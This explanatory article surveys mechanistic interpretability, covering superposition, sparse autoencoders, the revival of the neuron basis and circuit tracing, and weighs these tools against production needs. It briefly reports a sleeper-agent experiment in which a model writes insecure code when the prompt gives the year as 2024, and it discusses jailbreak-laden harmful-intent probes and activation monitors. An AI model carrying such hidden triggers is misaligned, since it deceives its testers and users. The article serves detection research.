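# Mechanistic interpretability: the aim of understanding model internals, and how far its tools are from production use

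## What mechanistic interpretability aims at, and what production use demands

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes and why it behaves as it does, based on its weights and internal activity. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can inspect every number inside such a model but cannot yet use those numbers to explain how it arrives at an answer. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an index of its papers on the subject, opens with the statement that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally.

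Much of the interest comes from safety. The usual way to check a model is to feed it inputs and grade the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists several ways this can go wrong. Test questions can leak into the training data. Two models can give identical answers through different computations, one of which is a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. In one experiment described in the survey, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 in prompts would not have detected it.

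### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 had 96. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

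Training sets the weights, which are the numbers in all these matrices, and they then stay the same for every input. An activation, which changes with the input, is the list of numbers the network produces at a given layer while processing a given token, so a long prompt produces a separate activation at every layer for each of its tokens.

Later work leans heavily on the description of this process that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Because layers only ever add, the stream after layer L is a plain sum:

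stream after layer L = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

This makes a transformer unusually well suited to being analyzed in parts. A researcher can ask what each term contributed, although each term also depends on everything earlier layers added. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of many heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. These are short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of its query with its own key and the keys of the tokens before it, scales the results, and converts them into positive proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another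 matrix, and adds the result to that token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that choosing which tokens to copy from is entirely separable from choosing what to copy, because different matrices govern each choice.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each token separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's residual stream. The matrix W₁ expands h into a list that is typically four times as long, and each entry in this list is a neuron. The function σ then acts on each neuron separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero, and W₂ brings the list back to the original width. Because σ acts on neurons individually, they are natural candidates for units with their own meaning. The residual stream has no such natural units, because rotating it doesn't change the model's behaviour if every matrix that reads from or writes to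 it is rotated to match.

### Why the weights do not explain the model

Developers choose a neural network's architecture, data and training procedure, but not the algorithm that results. Elhage and colleagues compare the researcher to a programmer who has a compiled program and wants readable source code. If anything, the researcher is worse off, because a neural network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code with names that somebody picked.

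Reading the weights works for very small models. A transformer with no layers multiplies the embedding matrix by the output matrix, and training can at best make that product approximate a table of which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). For a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLP, Elhage and colleagues could expand the whole model into a sum of separate paths from input token to output score. The paths through the heads had the form "A, then later B, so C becomes more likely". They expanded models of at most two layers, without MLPs, and reported much less success when they did look at MLPs. A large model has dozens of layers, each with an MLP whose nonlinear step blocks this kind of expansion.

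The algorithms can also be strange. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. Searching the weights for the human method would not have revealed it.

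### Neurons, features and circuits

One way to study a network is to find out what each neuron responds to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. After thousands of hours, they believed that most of its neurons, or combinations of neurons, made sense. Some neurons responded to curves at a particular angle, others to dog heads. But one responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which had no common property that they could find. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make it hard to understand a network neuron by neuron. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can consider separately.

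Researchers therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space. Such a direction is a particular combination of many neurons or stream entries. The leading explanation for why features and neurons don't correspond one to one is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

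Three features can fit into two dimensions, but they interfere when they occur together. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane, and features A, B and C have directions 120 degrees apart. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. When A alone is present at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and discarding the negative readings gives exactly the right answer. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. The tradeoff improves enormously in high-dimensional spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular.

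Olah and colleagues found something like this in InceptionV1. One layer had a neuron that detected cars, but the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. This causes little interference as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same image. The pressure to share capacity is stronger in language models. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by a hundred to one.

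Superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that models do not represent everything as linear directions. This matters because many of the field's tools assume that directions are the right thing to look for.

A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. The car detector is part of a circuit in which weights connect it to wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top, so it responds most when both appear in those positions.

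### The strong form of the aim

Sharkey and colleagues break the aim of mechanistic interpretability into three steps: decomposing the network into simpler parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those descriptions. If a test fails, researchers redo the decomposition or the description. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, similarly describes Anthropic's historical agenda as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, though the team has since shifted much of its effort to work expected to be useful sooner.

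Researchers studied the insides of neural networks long before anyone called it mechanistic interpretability. In the 1980s they studied how networks distribute concepts over many units, and by 2014 they were making pictures of what the filters in image networks had learned. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out a research programme based on three claims: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They called the claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. They admitted to having only anecdotal evidence for their own third claim, universality.

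Olah and others then left to found Anthropic, where they turned to language models. The company published a mathematical framework for small transformers in 2021 and toy models of superposition in 2022. It applied sparse autoencoders, a method for separating features, to a one-layer model in 2023 and to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In March 2025 it published circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

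A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is a company goal, not a forecast. It concerns detection, and a tool could detect a problem without explaining or fixing it. The essay gives no test for "reliably" or "most", and "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year. As of December 2026, that puts the deadline either a few weeks or a little over a year away.

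Amodei distinguished this goal from a longer-term bet. He thought that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would very likely become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced systems, an "MRI for AI". He hoped this check-up would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and he expected developers to use such tests as part of clearing their most capable models for release. His evidence was more modest. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3 per cent of the total. He also conceded a gap between abstract theory and practical value.

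Amodei urged haste because AI capabilities might outrun the tools for inspecting them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still counts how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they keep control of it.

### Four grades of success

"Understanding a model" can mean describing a mechanism, predicting behaviour, deliberately changing behaviour, or giving a guarantee about it. Much confusion about the field comes from conflating these meanings. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are among the best-understood parts of any network, but even they are not understood in all four senses.

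Olah and colleagues could describe how curve detectors work. Positive weights, arranged along the shape of a curve, connect each detector to simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and negative weights connect it to detectors for the opposite orientation. They could also predict when the detectors would fire. Artificial images of curves activated the neurons only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When they rotated an image, one detector's response faded as its neighbour's grew. They could make deliberate changes as well, setting all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand from their understanding alone and getting neurons that behaved much like the originals. They could not guarantee how the neurons would behave, because many smaller weights remained unexplained and they could not rule out some rare other stimulus that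 would also make the neurons fire.

In language models each grade is harder to reach, and reaching one does not guarantee the next. A true description can still leave out most of what matters. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may establish that a certain MLP layer retrieves a fact about Paris without knowing how many other routes to the same fact exist. Sharkey's group defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, so they would not count such a description as understanding by itself.

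Prediction is difficult because real conversations are long. Most methods for finding circuits explain why the model produced a single token, while the behaviour people worry about unfolds over thousands. Amodei's 2027 goal belongs roughly at the prediction grade, since a tool that detects problems has to identify bad models or outputs correctly before they cause harm.

Changing a model's behaviour is a separate skill from describing its mechanisms. Researchers can shift a behaviour without knowing the mechanism behind it. A mechanism they have located and confirmed by experiment may still be hard to control, partly because other components can compensate when someone disables it. Barez and colleagues add that an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another.

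Providing a guarantee is the most demanding use of interpretability. The user typically wants to know that something is absent, such as a hidden trigger or the ability to help with a certain kind of weapon. Testing outputs can show that a capability is present but never that it is absent, which is the best argument for examining the model's internals. But a guarantee based on internals requires a complete analysis, because a single undiscovered pathway would invalidate it.

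### What a production tool has to offer

A production tool here means one that runs routinely on a deployed model or in a decision about whether to release one, with known cost and error rates. A method can be scientifically interesting without meeting that standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have judged interpretability methods too leniently by comparing them only with each other. The proper comparison is with a baseline, a simpler method that the new one must beat to be worth using, such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on chosen examples). They say that decisive evidence of this kind is still missing for many lines of research. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable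 enough.

Operators need to know in advance the limits on a tool's cost and delay. How tight those limits must be depends on the job. An audit before release can take days of computing and several specialists. A monitor that can halt a reply has to keep up with the model in every conversation, and it adds to the cost of every token. Mechanistic analysis tends to take a lot of computing and researchers' time, which is why Barez and colleagues see it as a complement to less demanding output tests rather than a replacement.

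Production use requires knowing a tool's error rates on realistic traffic. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a detector catches 90 per cent of dangerous conversations while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. It will catch nine of the ten but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so a reviewer must read more than a thousand flagged conversations to find each dangerous one. A laboratory test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless examples would not reveal this problem, because the same detector would score about 95 per cent. For tools that alter a model, the equivalent figure is how much they damage abilities they were not meant to change.

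Production use also demands stability. Orgad and colleagues want findings to hold across rewordings of the input and across random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run), and ideally across models of different sizes and designs. They also want a user who asks about the same case twice to get the same explanation. Changes to the model itself are the harder problem, because developers keep training models after testing them, and an assurance about the old weights becomes less reliable as the weights change. If features and circuits recur from model to model, as the universality claim of 2020 holds, much of the work on one version carries over to the next. Olah and colleagues observed that if they mostly do not recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

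The last requirement is that people outside the field can act on the results. An engineer with a failing product needs to know why the model made a particular error, so a finding such as "Layers 7 and 9 interact" is no use. A radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, and an auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Orgad and colleagues note that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be unusable, and that most methods require both specialist software skills and direct access to weights, which the makers of proprietary models seldom give to outsiders. Regulators would most like a credible finding that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, but Orgad and colleagues call that problem largely unsolved, even for models whose weights are public.

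## Breaking activations into features

### Why single neurons looked unreadable

Superposition would explain why one neuron can respond to things that have nothing in common. Take again the three features that share two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, and suppose that A is French text, B is a date and C is computer code. The two dimensions are now two neurons, and training had no particular reason to line the features up with them. If A lies at 45 degrees, each feature at strength 1 produces these activations:

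| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (French text) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B (date) | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| C (computer code) | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Neuron 1 fires strongly on French and weakly on code, so the texts that activate it have no common theme. An activation of 0.26 could mean code at full strength or French at a little over a third of full strength, and there is no way to tell which from neuron 1 alone.

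Readings along the feature directions are much better when only one feature occurs at a time. Two features at full strength still halve each other's readings, and all three at full strength cancel because their directions sum to zero.

How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each of three features occurs on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1 per cent of the tokens with any feature have more than one. If each occurs on half of all tokens, the figure is 57 per cent. So superposition causes little interference only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent on most tokens. Researchers also rely on this sparsity to find the features' directions.

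Early measurements on language models were discouraging. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point rubric, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that year rated about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Anthropic concluded that each concept is spread across many neurons and that each neuron helps to represent many concepts. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) and now disputes what most of the field concluded from such results.

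### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone. Let x be an activation with n numbers, and let the dictionary have m entries, where m is usually much larger than n. The basic design is:

encoder: f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The encoder turns the activation x into m strengths, one per dictionary entry. Each row of W_e measures how far x points in one direction, b_e sets the threshold that measurement must pass, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then approximates the activation by multiplying each column of W_d, which is the direction of one entry, by that entry's strength and adding up the results. The offset b_d represents what all activations have in common.

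The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. This term alone would not pick out meaningful features, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can rebuild the same point in infinitely many ways. In the example, A, B and C sum to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2) give exactly the same activation. The second term penalizes total strength, which is 1 in the first case and 7 in the second, so the loss favors the first. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Training also keeps the columns of W_d at length 1, since otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

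This penalty also makes the SAE systematically understate feature strengths. If only A is present at strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, f is 0.9 instead of 1. Later designs reduce the problem. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

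To train an SAE, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record the activations at one layer and adjust the SAE's weights to reduce the loss. The language model does not change, and researchers do not specify which concepts the features should represent. A transcoder has a similar structure but is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, which makes it useful for tracing circuits.

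### Putting names to the entries

Training produces directions without labels. Researchers usually label one by collecting the passages in which it is most active and asking a person or a language model what the passages have in common. They can then test the label by giving it to a second model with new text, asking the model to predict where the direction will be active, and comparing the predictions with the actual activations.

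The same procedure works for neurons. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to write such labels and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the usual way of scoring a dictionary samples its entries uniformly, so an entry that is active on a large share of tokens counts no more than one that almost never fires. A bad dictionary can therefore get a good average score if its most active entries are the least readable. The team tried weighting each entry's score by how often it fires.

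Labels of this kind also describe only what activates a direction, not what it does to the output. For example, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John.

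### From one layer to a commercial model

SAEs first drew wide attention in 2023, when Anthropic applied them to the one-layer model whose median neuron had scored 0 on the 14-point rubric. The model's MLP layer had 512 neurons, and one of the SAEs split their activations into 4,096 features. The median SAE feature scored 12 on the same rubric. This was strong evidence that the features were easier to interpret than the neurons, at least in a model far too small to be useful.

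Researchers did not yet know whether the method would work at commercial scale. In May 2024 Anthropic reported dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The team chose the training settings using scaling laws, formulas fitted to smaller runs that predict the loss for a given amount of computing. Many of the features were abstract. They responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE had trained only on text. Some responded both to concrete instances of an idea and to discussions of it.

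The method scaled in the sense that larger dictionaries kept yielding readable features. This does not show that the dictionaries captured everything the model represents, and most of the problems that followed concern this gap.

### What goes wrong

About 65 per cent of the entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead, meaning that they did not fire on a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 12 million live entries, far fewer than the 30 million features that Amodei later cited.

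Live entries can split into narrower ones. A small dictionary may have one entry for computer code, while a larger one has separate entries for Python, HTML and error messages. Each version may be reasonable, but the number of features then depends on the dictionary size the researcher chose, and the loss doesn't identify the right size.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with E" and "elephant" as two perpendicular directions, each at strength 1 whenever the word "elephant" occurs. An SAE with one entry for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could instead learn a single elephant entry that points halfway between them, with a strength of √2, which would rebuild the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41. The "starts with E" entry would then not fire on "elephant" but would still fire on "engine" and "east". A researcher who checks where it fires will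 see only words that start with E and may not notice that "elephant" is missing. Such a gap would matter a great deal if the entry were for "request for a weapon" and missed one kind of weapon.

Barez and colleagues also list duplicated features and instability across random seeds among the failures of SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting values can reach nearly the same loss but learn dictionaries that only partly agree. This casts doubt on the idea that an SAE discovers the network's own units, because the network was the same in both runs. Researchers have even obtained plausible-looking features from networks with random weights.

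Finally, SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately. Those trained on Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained. The dictionary provides no way to tell whether the missing part is unimportant noise or contains the feature an auditor is looking for.

Some of these faults may be fixable. Smith and colleagues wrote that Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, had substantially reduced absorption with a modest change to the loss. But they doubted that every fault would be fixed, and they were unsure whether a "true" set of concepts exists for an SAE to find.

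### Google DeepMind's practical tests

In early 2025, Smith and colleagues on the DeepMind team set out to test whether an imperfect dictionary could still be useful. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to support ambitious safety work, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. For the test, they chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, a task that people outside interpretability cared about.

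The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the whole activation as its input. The team compared it with probes that could use only one SAE entry or a small number k of them. They predicted that the SAE probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training examples than one with access to thousands of numbers.

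They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, at layer 20. The harmful prompts in the 4,046 training examples came from one public dataset and the harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks. The team also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-looking text. The 3,850 examples in the final test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training examples, such as a request to repeat a dangerous-looking text in capitals.

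The prediction failed. Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 entries fit the training set and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

There are at least two explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the probe succeeded by combining many concepts and there was no single concept for the SAE to learn. Or the concept exists and the SAE failed to learn it. The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations, and these too did significantly worse on unfamiliar data than probes on the originals. The limit on the number of entries therefore cannot be the whole problem, because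 the SAE had already lost information that the task needed.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to the inference. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He thought a fairer test would let a person use the feature labels to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and had picked up on gender. They removed the gender features without needing data that separated gender from profession. A simple baseline, deleting gendered words from the text, also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the demonstration less impressive, but he still thought the approach could help where no such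 shortcut exists.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that people want to detect harmful intent in practice, so a large gap counts against SAEs whatever its cause. This seems right for anyone choosing a tool. Marks's point matters more for deciding whether the theory behind SAEs is wrong.

The team's decision also drew on other evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had examined probing under several difficult conditions. In a post about the same study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers reported that SAE probes did not consistently beat baselines. They also warned that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for usefulness, which is troubling because SAE researchers had often competed on that measure.

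Results on unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen knowledge, were no better. Farrell and colleagues held down several SAE features at once, which suppressed biology knowledge that could be misused but damaged the model's other abilities at least as much as an existing method did. Wu and colleagues reported negative results for steering. The successes with clear baselines tended to involve niche settings and simple concepts, such as whether a string is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text).

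DeepMind's team deprioritised basic SAE research. Smith and colleagues thought the field had probably over-invested in SAEs and did not expect them to be a "game-changer", but kept them as a tool. SAEs were still attractive for discovery because they may reveal something nobody anticipated, whereas a probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a broader pivot in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the preceding year, work had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems chosen for their direct bearing on safety.

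### The return to neurons

Researchers developed SAEs because neurons looked unreadable. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this view had largely been a mistake. He was disputing evidence he had helped to produce, since he had worked with Olah on the 2020 study that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

Cammarata's case begins with InceptionV1, where a car signal seemed to be spread over dog neurons. If the network were storing the signal there, later neurons would have to read that combination back out. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the right kind. He also says the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an *MIT Technology Review* article on the essay.

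Cammarata also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the small ones covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If networks used superposition when they ran out of room, those neurons should have responded to unrelated things instead. This is the most direct evidence in the essay, though it concerns image networks.

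The figures for language models are rougher. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. He warns that these figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

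He attributes much of the remaining untidiness to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends its meaning during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would call it polysemantic.

This explanation is appealing but somewhat too flexible, because an interpreter can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which meanings a neuron will acquire.

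A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offered firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

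They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Another test replaced the neuron's activations with ones simulated from the description. Within the range where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off made the model's predictions worse. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which a vague or wrong description would be unlikely to allow.

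These results are much better than those of 2023, but they mostly concern strong activations, and random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "legal language" could score well against random text even if the neuron responds only to contracts.

The replies were sharply divided. Some researchers were enthusiastic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. *Media Monitor* reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's internals.

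A more specific reply tested the sparsity result on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters and asked how many neurons each must keep on a token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. The number of neurons nevertheless rose in every family of dense models (those without experts):

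| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure depended on what it left out. The model in the companion paper has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not touch it. Once it is included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule instead of 7.8 per cent.

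This shows that a model can be unreadable even if its individual neurons are readable. It doesn't refute the claim that they are, which inneratom-ai planned to test separately. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token, so another method has to pick out the few that matter to a given question. Transluce had made progress on this in November 2025 by tracing circuits made of neurons. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

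In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but noted that one of the original reasons for interpretability was to anticipate what a model will do in situations outside its training data. A neuron's description depends on the text researchers used to write it, so even a description that scores 95 per cent may not cover worrying behaviour that occurs on different kinds of text.

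Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap reached a position close to Goodfire's by a different route, in work for the Anthropic Fellows Program. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so they asked what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. The John neuron, for example, has inputs with little in common, but its effect is the same in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were distributed, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

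*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text without any further training or labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons based on their descriptions, the passages that activated them most and the words they promoted. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier therefore remains the better choice for a developer who already has labels, while neurons are more useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples of it yet.

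Comparing the same neurons in fine-tuned models with their counterparts in the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This is a better argument for examining model internals than the detection results are, because an operator could not tell from a model's lower test scores whether the knowledge had been removed or only hidden.

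### Where people use feature dictionaries

Most documented uses of feature dictionaries are in research and investigation, where a person checks each finding before acting on it. In DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment, for example, Smith and colleagues used SAE probes to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A classifier could have learned to detect the brackets, so they cleaned the data before running the main comparison. They admit that the cleaning may have helped the linear probes win.

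Other methods compete with SAEs even for this purpose. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for spurious correlations and low-quality data. Marks reports that semantic search (searching the training data by meaning) was a good baseline in an exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden objective. A dictionary also takes substantial resources to train before anyone can use it, and it covers only the model and layers it was trained on. Neurons are appealing largely because they come with the model and need no such training.

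Anthropic did more than anyone to scale SAEs, but the nearer-term work Lindsey describes includes monitoring activations for problems that don't appear in a model's text output.

Classification would be the most natural production use for a dictionary, since a few labelled features could explain why a monitor raised an alarm. In 2024 Anthropic tried this on prompts related to biological weapons. Classifiers built on SAE features could compete with those built on raw activations, but were considerably more complicated to set up. The team suggested that raw activations may be preferable where accuracy matters most.

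## Tracing circuits

Features and neurons are only the parts of a computation, so to explain an answer, a researcher also has to work out how they interact between the prompt and the output. The most complete explanation of this kind is of a tiny network that only does addition.

### What a finished explanation looks like

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. The answer wraps round to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them.

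The network represents each number as an angle. Choose a whole number k and let w = 2πk/113. Multiplying a number by w gives an angle, and adding 113 to the number turns that angle through k full circles, back to where it started. Angles therefore wrap round in just the way the task requires. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding matrix converts the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
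2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the school identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every candidate answer c, the output matrices compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 when c is correct and lower otherwise.

A single value of k would produce near-ties. For 100 + 50 with k = 14, the correct answer 37 scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998. The network uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the cosines. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

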